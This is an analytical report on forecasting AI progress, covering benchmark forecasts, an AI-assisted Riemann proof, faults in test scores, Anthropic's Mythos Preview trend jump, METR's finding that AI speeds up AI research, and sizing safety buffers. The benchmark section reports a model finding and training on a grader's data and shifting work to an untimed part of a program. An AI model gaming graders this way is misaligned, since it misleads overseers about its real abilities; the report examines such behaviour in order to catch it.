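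AI Digest recruited the survey's respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of experts. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, but their benchmark forecasts were no more accurate than those of respondents who expected this later. The survey is therefore weak evidence for short timelines, even though its median forecasts were good.

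*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted even faster progress. It describes AI taking over most AI research during 2027 and includes numerical predictions that could be checked along the way. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that quantitative progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, changes that take ten months in the scenario would take about fifteen in reality.

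The clearest miss was again on SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it actually rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The authors got the 65% figure by averaging over categories such as compute and revenue. Giving each of the 15 predictions equal weight would have raised the average to 75%, with a median of 84%, but seven of those predictions concerned compute. The authors also had to decide which of their own forecasts to grade. For METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, progress was at 104% of the pace in their underlying model, but at 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error. People who grade their own forecasts have an incentive to choose the more favorable figure, so it helps that the authors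 reported both.

### The forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the broadest current source of forecasts. It regularly surveys more than 330 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as tracking what each group believes about AI and why.

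In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year, at 80% reliability instead of the usual 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This increase over the earlier record was 84% of the gain that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

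The experts forecast a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months. That is one doubling about every seven months, the same as METR's first estimate in March 2025. The more recent pace at 50% reliability, a doubling about every four months, would have led to a forecast of about 6.4 hours. The experts were therefore either forecasting a slowdown or relying on an old estimate.

Their longer-range forecasts implied even slower progress. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. Even at one doubling every seven months, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 would pass eight hours in September 2027.

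Some forecasters started from the trend. Cotra predicted a top ECI score of 169 for the end of 2026. The record at the time was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so the forecast nearly matched a straight-line projection. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, 5 points above the prediction with seven weeks left in the year. Up to 3 of those points may come from Epoch AI's revision of the index, and the rest amounts to less than two months of progress.

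Cotra's median forecast for METR's 50% time horizon was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under 15 hours. Models had reached 27 hours by November, a little above the median, though the gap might be larger on METR's original tasks.

AI progress in mathematics was faster than Cotra expected. Cotra predicted that AI would score about 80% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by the end of the year. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the much harder fourth tier in June, so that forecast was almost certainly too low. Cotra also gave only about a 20% chance that AI would be able to write a publishable paper from scratch for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that each solved a well-known open problem.

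*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. A typical trajectory from its model reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The best measured horizon at 50% reliability is 27 hours, and the horizon at 80% is always shorter. At the end of 2025, the same trajectory had matched the measured results almost exactly. A forecast that assumes accelerating progress can match the data for a year and still be far off the next, because most of its predicted gain comes late.

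The 2026 AI Digest survey, which closed on 25 January 2026, can't be fully scored until the year is over. It also covers revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research.

### Mathematical results with no score history

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a simple formula. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls it "the most classical and compelling" of the seven prize problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

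A benchmark score can rise gradually from 40% to 50%, but a famous problem is either solved or unsolved, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The only baseline is people's earlier predictions of when it would be solved.

In July 2025, 65 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median date of April 2044 for a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis, and a 25% chance that it would come before June 2030. The median appears beside a related question by casens (2021), *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?*. The proof came more than 17 years before the median date. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, reports that the median was still 2035 a few days before the announcement, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier.

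There had been several public signs by then. Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported in August that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is also a Millennium problem. The October manuscripts included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had worked through that proof by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

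The Metaculus median had moved from the 2040s, where it still was in July 2026. It probably lagged behind what people believed, because many forecasters on the site don't keep their predictions up to date, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He doubts even a fully current median would have been close to 2026.

Mowshowitz also describes a forecast by Claude, which gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Even the Metaculus median, which was nine years away, implied a chance of about 0.8% in any 40 days, assuming the chance of a proof is constant over time. That is 17 times Claude's figure. Claude later said its biggest mistake was not considering why someone would ask. The question was itself a hint that a proof might already exist.

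Forecasts about mathematics in general were better than forecasts about this one problem. In April 2026, traders in a small Manifold market, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, put the chance of a solution before 2027 at 29%. Someone who thinks AI is about to become very good at mathematics may not know which problem it will solve first, but they can express that belief by forecasting on a question that covers 129 problems.

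The forecasts also depended on each question's rules. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 its experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. But a solution counted only once the Clay Mathematics Institute recognised it, which requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The 10% therefore cannot be read as the experts' belief about what AI would achieve. Mayland noticed the recognition rule and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2027 question will resolve as "no" under the rules even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026, so Mayland's 2% will score better than the median expert's 10%.

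Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has similar complications, because the AI must work independently and the proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030, and their median date was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude towards the right approach, so the Riemann proof may not meet the independence condition.

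Experts who gave low probabilities in the LEAP survey often argued that current models could not produce the new concepts such problems require. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. Those who gave high probabilities more often cited Hassabis. His estimate of the timing was close, since Navier–Stokes was solved about 20 months after his statement, though by OpenAI rather than DeepMind. Sceptics still had a reasonable case for discounting his estimate, because DeepMind had a commercial interest in making it.

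A surprising proof could also mean that the problem was easier than people thought. Häggström quotes a reply to this argument from Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, who said that better AI algorithms may then also be easier to find than people think. A single proof can't show whether forecasters overestimated the problem or underestimated the AI. The 722 manuscripts make it less likely that AI happened to find one area of mathematics that was easier than expected, since the same error across many problems suggests that forecasters misjudged the AI. But OpenAI published its successes without saying how many problems it had attempted, so readers can't calculate a success rate as they could with a benchmark.

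Some people changed their forecasts before the Riemann proof. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published a week before the proof, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. Patel argues that AI research, like the mathematics AI is best at, rewards persistence and the ability to combine known ideas on well-defined problems. He concedes that there is little evidence of AI posing deep new questions, but thinks AI companies need that less than mathematicians do.

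Others drew weaker conclusions from the same events. In late November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, gave more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median forecast for full automation was still 2040.

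Before the proof, prediction market traders gave a 5% chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028. A week later, they gave more than 50%. P versus NP is the Millennium problem of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz considers the jump an overreaction, though he thinks 5% had been too low.

### Why forecasters were wrong

Some of the forecasting errors came from ignoring trends. Epoch AI read the reasons people gave for their Cybench forecasts and found that many had described the tasks as hard without looking at how fast scores were rising. LEAP's time-horizon forecasts were also below the recent trend. But forecasters who relied on trends would still have missed the largest surprises, the 2022 MATH result and the Riemann proof.

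Outdated starting values cause large forecast misses when a quantity grows quickly. The 2025 survey also asked for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times the forecast. AI Digest had given forecasters a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used an August figure for OpenAI, but the actual level at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The outdated baseline accounts for a factor of 1.36, or about half of the miss. The remaining factor of 1.4 is forecasting error, because revenue grew 4.8-fold while the median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth.

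Forecasters can also be wrong about the resources used to train a model. In the 2022 tournament, both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost $100 million to $180 million. In 2023 Cotra thought the cost would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. Forecasters who expect so little spending will also tend to expect low benchmark scores, even if they know exactly how scores depend on compute.

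Developers choose which scores to publish, and many people predicted low Cybench scores because they thought companies would avoid advertising how well their models could hack. Anthropic reported 82% anyway. Similar reasoning may have lowered forecasts about OpenAI's risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, which it did. But Epoch AI thinks the forecasters' main error was not expecting the models to give much help to people without expert training.

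The choice of questions affects how accurate forecasters appear. Organizers usually ask about existing benchmarks that have room to improve, which favors gradual progress that forecasters can anticipate. The 2025 survey's benchmark forecasts would look excellent without Cybench, but its forecasts would look poor if it had asked only about Cybench and revenue. Adding broad questions, such as whether AI will solve any problem on a long list, would capture more of the abilities that nobody has thought to ask about than adding another benchmark would.

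## Checking whether a surprise is real and what caused it

A large residual can come from the test instead of the model. Seven common faults each leave a sign that an analyst can look for before asking what made the model better.

| Possible fault | Sign of it |
|---|---|
| Test questions in the training data | The model does much worse on new or private questions of the same difficulty |
| Faulty questions or graders | The score is higher than a perfect model could honestly earn, or correct answers fail |
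| A larger running budget | The gain shrinks when every model gets the same budget |
| Better elicitation | An older model also improves with the new prompts and tools |
| A developer's own score | Independent testers get a lower one |
| Sampling error | The gain is smaller than about two standard errors |
| Selection of record results | The same model does less well when someone tests it again |

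### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it. ARC-AGI's visual puzzles had been very hard for language models, but o3 solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished puzzles in a test by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. A second configuration solved 87.5%, and the 12-point gain came entirely from using 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize initially estimated that the first configuration cost about $20 per puzzle, which implies about $3,400 for the second, and later raised both figures roughly tenfold.

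When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it again. The model solved 41% of the puzzles at its low setting and 53% at its medium one. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was not the one from December. The company had trained the December model on the benchmark's public practice puzzles. ARC Prize publishes these puzzles for training, but using them makes the December score harder to compare with the scores of models that weren't trained on them.

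The FrontierMath result also shrank. OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when the previous record was 2%. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released model and got about 10%. To see whether chance could explain the gap, one can use the standard error of a score p on n questions:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

OpenAI tested on 180 problems and Epoch AI on 290, so the standard errors of their scores are 3.2 and 1.8 points, and the standard error of the difference is 3.7. The 15-point gap is about four times that, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better agent software or more computation, and that one set of problems might have been harder than the other. Part of the surprise was still real, because 10% was five times the old record.

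### Leaked questions and faulty graders

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and automatic tests check whether a model's solution works. According to *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems in February 2026 and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions. Other tests checked for features the description had not asked for.

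If nobody can fairly solve those 82 problems, the highest legitimate score is 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 93.9%, so it must have passed the tests on at least 51 of them. Memorised solutions are a more natural explanation for so many passes than guessing, although a good programmer might sometimes guess a missing function name. The score was ten months ahead of the benchmark's trend, mostly because records had barely moved for nearly a year. Memorisation is also a concern for the 97% that Claude Opus 5 later reached with a simple agent, since that score requires passing at least 67 of the 82.

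Anthropic had an AI judge estimate the probability that Mythos Preview had memorised each solution, and concluded that "memorization is not a primary explanation" for the improvement. But the judge's median estimate was 35% for SWE-bench Verified and 42% for SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Pro is a newer benchmark whose designers chose software with strict licences so that fewer solutions would end up in training data, and OpenAI had found much less leakage in it. Either its solutions have leaked more than people thought or the judge's estimates are unreliable, and neither possibility supports Anthropic's conclusion. *How good is Mythos?* proposes checking for memorisation more directly by giving the model only the first sentence of a problem and asking for the rest.

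Models can also exploit a grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a forecasting task in which the model found the data the grader would use and trained on it. In another task, which timed a training program, the model moved the work to a part of the program that wasn't timed. Anthropic excluded such trials and had people check the highest scores.

Correcting a grader can also create a false surprise. Anthropic found that its Cybench grader had marked some successful answers as wrong. Comparing a corrected score with an older, uncorrected one would overstate how much the models had improved.

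### Budgets, tools and chance

Better tools can have a larger effect than the difference between two generations of models. The software that lets a model run code and use tools is called the scaffold. One of Anthropic's tests measures how many times faster a model can make a kernel, a small program that runs on a specialised processor.

| Model | Scaffold | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | 190 times |
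| Claude Opus 4.6 | experimental | 427 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | standard | 399 times |

With the same scaffold, Mythos Preview did more than twice as well as Opus 4.6, but comparing each model's best published result would make Mythos Preview look slightly worse. Such comparisons more often wrongly favor the newer model, because developers usually put more effort into testing their newest model. Anthropic also found a bug that had limited the amount of text available to Opus 4.6 during these tests, and reran them.

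Equal budgets are hard to define because a budget can be measured in tokens or in money. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack on a company's network. With the same number of tokens, the two models completed about the same number of steps. GPT-5.5's tokens were four to five times cheaper, so it might well have done better than Mythos Preview with the same amount of money.

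In that test, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. The difference is 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 19, so these attempts cannot show which model is better.

The more results people look at, the more likely they are to find a surprising one. Across 20 independent benchmarks, there is a 64% chance that at least one of a model's scores falls outside its 95% prediction interval, even if every forecast is sound. Mythos Preview mistook chance variation for an improvement while optimising a program. It ran about 160 further experiments, most of them on identical code, and recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the typical time was about 7.58. That is about two standard deviations below normal, and chance alone should produce three or four such results in 160 runs.

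### What can cause a real surprise

If a residual remains after these checks, the model really is better than the forecast implied. There are four main explanations, and several can be true at once.

A larger training run should improve performance on almost everything. It produces a jump when the larger model arrives, while smaller models from the same developer stay near the old trend. The developer's compute figures would show whether a larger run caused the jump, but companies rarely publish them. Revenue is a rough guide, because more revenue means more money for compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold.

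A new training method raises scores without more compute, and other developers' models should show a similar jump once those developers adopt it. Reasoning models are the clearest example. The gains should also be largest where the method works best, which for reasoning models is mathematics and programming.

Training aimed at a benchmark's subject should produce a large residual on that benchmark and similar ones, but a small one elsewhere. The best test is to evaluate the model on new tasks in the same field that the developer has not seen.

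AI help with the research is the hardest cause to identify. It should speed up the discovery of better methods, so progress should get faster over several models, and faster still as the AI assistants improve. But a run of good ideas from human researchers could produce the same pattern. Telling the two apart requires internal records of who or what made each advance and of changes in staff and compute.

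### The slope ratio of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, mainly because the model was so good at hacking. To measure the jump in general ability, the company created its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so other developers cannot train on them, but outsiders cannot check the scores.

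Anthropic then took the Claude models that had set a record on the index, chose a date for a possible trend break, fitted a line to each side and divided the later slope by the earlier one to get a slope ratio. It tried three break dates, the releases of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026.

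The range is so wide because the ratio depends mostly on one new model. If the later line starts on the old trend and ends at the newest model, the ratio is:

ratio = 1 + r / (b × t)

Here r is how far the newest model scores above the old trend, b is the old slope in points per year, and t is the number of years since the break. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an old trend that rose 13.6 points a year. The table shows the ratio for three break dates, and what it would be if the model's true score were 2 points lower.

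| Time between the break and the new model | Residual of 5.8 points | Residual of 3.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (Opus 4.6) | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 4.4 months (Opus 4.5) | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 1.3 |

These ratios differ somewhat from Anthropic's, whose fits also use the models in between. But they show that the same score from the same model can imply that progress became 1.4 times as fast or more than three times as fast. The ratios also depend on the release date. If Anthropic had announced the model a month later, the ratio in the first row would have been 2.4 instead of 3.6. The residual is a steadier measure. Here it is 5.8 points, or about five months of progress at the old pace.

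Even the residual is uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well. Anthropic tested the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a trend break when it first comes out. This is a good test because the newest point on a graph often looks unusual. Anthropic concluded that the trend had bent upwards, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method.

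### Anthropic's reasons for not crediting AI

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI assistance had not doubled its pace of progress:

1. It traced the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI models available at the time had not helped much.
2. A model's score reflects the work that went into building it. Any AI help must have come from earlier Claude models, so the score contains no information about how much Mythos Preview would speed up later work.
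3. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs compute for experiments. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.
4. Early reports that the model had made major research discoveries turned out to be exaggerated. In some cases it had carried out a plan that a person had given it.

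The first reason is the most direct evidence, but Anthropic shared the details only with some outside reviewers. The second is correct, but it is about which model deserves the credit and leaves open whether AI caused the jump. The fourth shows that people tend to overstate AI's contributions at first. Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only on positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

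The third reason drew the most criticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the survey mostly captured "vibes" and had no clear link to any definition of productivity, and that Anthropic should publish the calculation or let outsiders review it. METR (2026) had similar doubts about the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain.

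### Comparing Mythos Preview with other developers' models

Anthropic's graph compares Mythos Preview only with earlier Claude models. The surprise is much smaller when the model is compared with the whole industry. *How good is Mythos?* estimates the model's score on the public ECI in three ways.

| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores on Epoch AI's benchmarks | 160.35 | 1 (range −1 to 3.7) |
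| The same, with SWE-bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified and a few more benchmarks | 161.5 | 2 (0.3 to 4.5) |
| Conversion from Anthropic's index | 161 | 1.6 (−1 to 4) |

So Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend and one or two months ahead of the industry's. Both figures can be right, because Anthropic had been behind OpenAI and part of the jump was catching up. Even the smaller figure may be too high, because the analysis dates other models by their general release but Mythos Preview, which had none, by its announcement. Claude Fable 5, which the public could use from June, was almost exactly on the industry trend for reasoning models.

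People made their strongest claims for Mythos Preview about cybersecurity, where analysts disagreed about how far ahead of trend it was. *How good is Mythos?* combines several tests and puts it only 0.75 months ahead, behind GPT-5.5 at 1.4 months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combines about 15 benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead, with a 90% range of 3 to 13, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5.

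Epoch AI gives two explanations for the disagreement. First, some of the early tests used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the version partners received in April was much stronger. Second, many of the early benchmarks were almost too easy for both models. On CyberGym, where models reproduce known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. The May analysis treats these close scores as its best evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI thinks vague task descriptions make much higher scores nearly impossible, in which case the two models would score about the same even if one were far better. Newer and harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym do show a difference between them. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore better, though its range is wide because there are few results.

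The seven months mainly apply to exploiting known flaws. There is less evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding new ones. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so the increase may reflect a larger budget for running the model. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms.

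### The return to the old trend

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model. Its system card put it 1.0 point above the old trend, or less than a month ahead of it. This fits the idea that much of Mythos Preview's jump came from its larger size. A better training method that worked equally well at every size should have lifted Opus 4.7 too.

Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence about AI's help with research. Anthropic's staff had used an early version of Mythos Preview for only about seven weeks before Opus 4.7 came out, so Mythos Preview had little time to contribute. Opus 4.7 also didn't change the slope ratio, because Anthropic's test counts only models that set a new high score, and Mythos Preview had already scored higher.

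Later models gave clearer evidence of a faster pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports estimated speed-ups of at least 1.5 times in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model, from Anthropic's smallest line. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI timelines, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

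### METR's assessment

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to examine the question. They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

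METR's main public measurement is again the AECI. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This ratio is much more stable than the one from April because it covers a year of models. By the formula above, a 2-point error in the last score would change it by only about 0.15. The ratio still depends on other choices in the analysis, and METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 across different reasonable analyses.

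The public models' scores still fit a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace, as Mowshowitz notes. The evidence that the pace also changed comes from models Anthropic had not released, which continue the steeper climb. dprkay points out that two of these share a date with a public model and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. They may be other versions of the same models, in which case they add less independent evidence than separate models would.

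When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores implied, which would make the recent gains look too large, or because Anthropic trains less for benchmarks than its competitors do. The first explanation would weaken the finding, while the second would mainly make the comparison with other companies unfair.

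METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase would come from AI and 0.2 from everything else. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the faster pace began. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute, the simplest alternative explanation, was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may not extend to messier work.

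Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Halfway through, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

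Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, one indicator in the document's private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

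### Could AI have had this much effect?

One way to test METR's attribution without the redacted evidence is to calculate how much faster researchers would have to work, as Cotra (2026) does in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

A model's ability depends on training compute and algorithms. If compute grows at its usual rate, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two and a half to three times as fast. Cotra widens this to two to three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast requires labour to speed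 up four to nine times. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly 12-fold gain, close to Cotra's estimate. But the staff figure comes from the kind of survey that METR considers unreliable, so it only weakly supports that estimate. Cotra's estimate is about a quarter of the 40-fold gain that Anthropic's April calculation implies. If Anthropic's formula is right, even a 12-fold gain is too small to double the pace.

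*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread that was still growing in November 2026, offers a rival explanation that needs little help from AI, which is that large-scale training for reasoning reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. The thread compares each company's models separately. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not roughly double until late 2025. Anthropic's change is also visible in the public ECI.

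This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered more at the beginning. Anyone who credits AI would also have to explain why OpenAI's pace did not double a second time, even though it too had coding agents in late 2025. METR's interviews and internal data might explain this, but the relevant parts are redacted. New models will help separate the two explanations. If Anthropic was catching up on reasoning training, its scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new pace or slow down. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the line should bend upwards again, both for Anthropic and for other companies whose AI is equally good at research.

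## Planning safety measures around what cannot be predicted

METR's assessment of why Anthropic's models were improving so quickly came seven months after the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. Developers have to decide on precautions much sooner, so a safety plan must cover gains that nobody predicted or has yet explained.

In most safety plans, the developer defines a danger level, the ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. One example is the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer tests its models from time to time and adds precautions when one gets too close to that level. These might be filters that block dangerous requests, or better protection against theft of the model's parameters.

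Planning safety measures depends on a forecast because tests happen at intervals and precautions take time to build. A model may be safely below the danger level at one test, and its successor may exceed that level before the next test.

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026, when early evidence suggested that its upcoming model Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. A separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made the problem more urgent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold while it improved monitoring and security. Eleven days after OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached Critical, many research tasks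 were still waiting for more secure computer systems.

### How large the buffer should be

A safety buffer is the margin between the capability level that triggers precautions and the danger level. A simple rule for its size is:

buffer = pace × (test interval + preparation time) + allowance for surprise

The rule assumes the worst timing. Suppose a model scores just below the trigger, so the developer does nothing. The buffer then has to cover any improvement in models before the next test, plus any further improvement while the developer builds the precautions.

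Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models were gaining 13.6 points a year on the company's own capability index. If Anthropic tested every three months and had its precautions ready in advance, it would plan for the expected gain of 3.4 points between tests. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend. A surprise of that size would raise the gain to 9.2 points, 2.7 times the planned amount. The table shows the effect of other intervals.

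| Test interval | Preparation time | Expected gain | Gain with a 5.8-point surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | none | 1.1 points | 6.9 points |
| 3 months | none | 3.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 3 months | 3 months | 6.8 points | 12.6 points |
| 6 months | 6 months | 13.6 points | 19.4 points |

Testing every month instead of every three months cuts the expected gain between tests by two-thirds, but it cuts the combined gain from the expected trend and a surprise jump by only a quarter, because a jump that arrives with one new model is just as large however often the developer tests finished models. Testing partly trained versions of the new model helps more, because the model gains most of its abilities over weeks or months of training, though some can still appear abruptly.

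For METR's time horizon, the buffer is a ratio instead of a number of points. At the latest estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon grows about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. If the danger level is a time horizon of 100 hours, and the developer needs three months between tests and three months to prepare, the trigger should be about 32 hours. Allowing for one unexpected extra doubling would lower it to about 16 hours.

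A buffer can also become too small when progress speeds up. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, which means 1.8-fold growth in six months. A developer that chose a six-month test interval on that basis would now have to test about every three months to keep the growth between tests the same.

A developer needs a smaller buffer if it is willing to hold back every stronger model until the precautions are ready, because the preparation time then adds nothing to the gain. In the last row of the table, the expected gain would fall from 13.6 points to 6.8. Holding models back works well for risks that come from public release, but less well for risks inside the company, because a model with access to internal systems could do damage before anyone has tested it.

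The buffer should also allow for tests that underestimate a model. Anthropic found in a 2024 review of its compliance with its own policy that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. If those techniques would have added 3 points to a score, the buffer needs to be 3 points larger.

### Where the allowance should come from

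If a developer bases the allowance on how closely past models have followed the trend, it may be too small. The six reasoning models that had set ECI records by August 2025 were typically about 1.1 points from the line fitted to them, but the analyst fits the line after seeing the scores and positions it to keep the distances small. Safety plans rely on forecasts made in advance, which can be much further off, so even an allowance of 2 or 3 points may not be enough.

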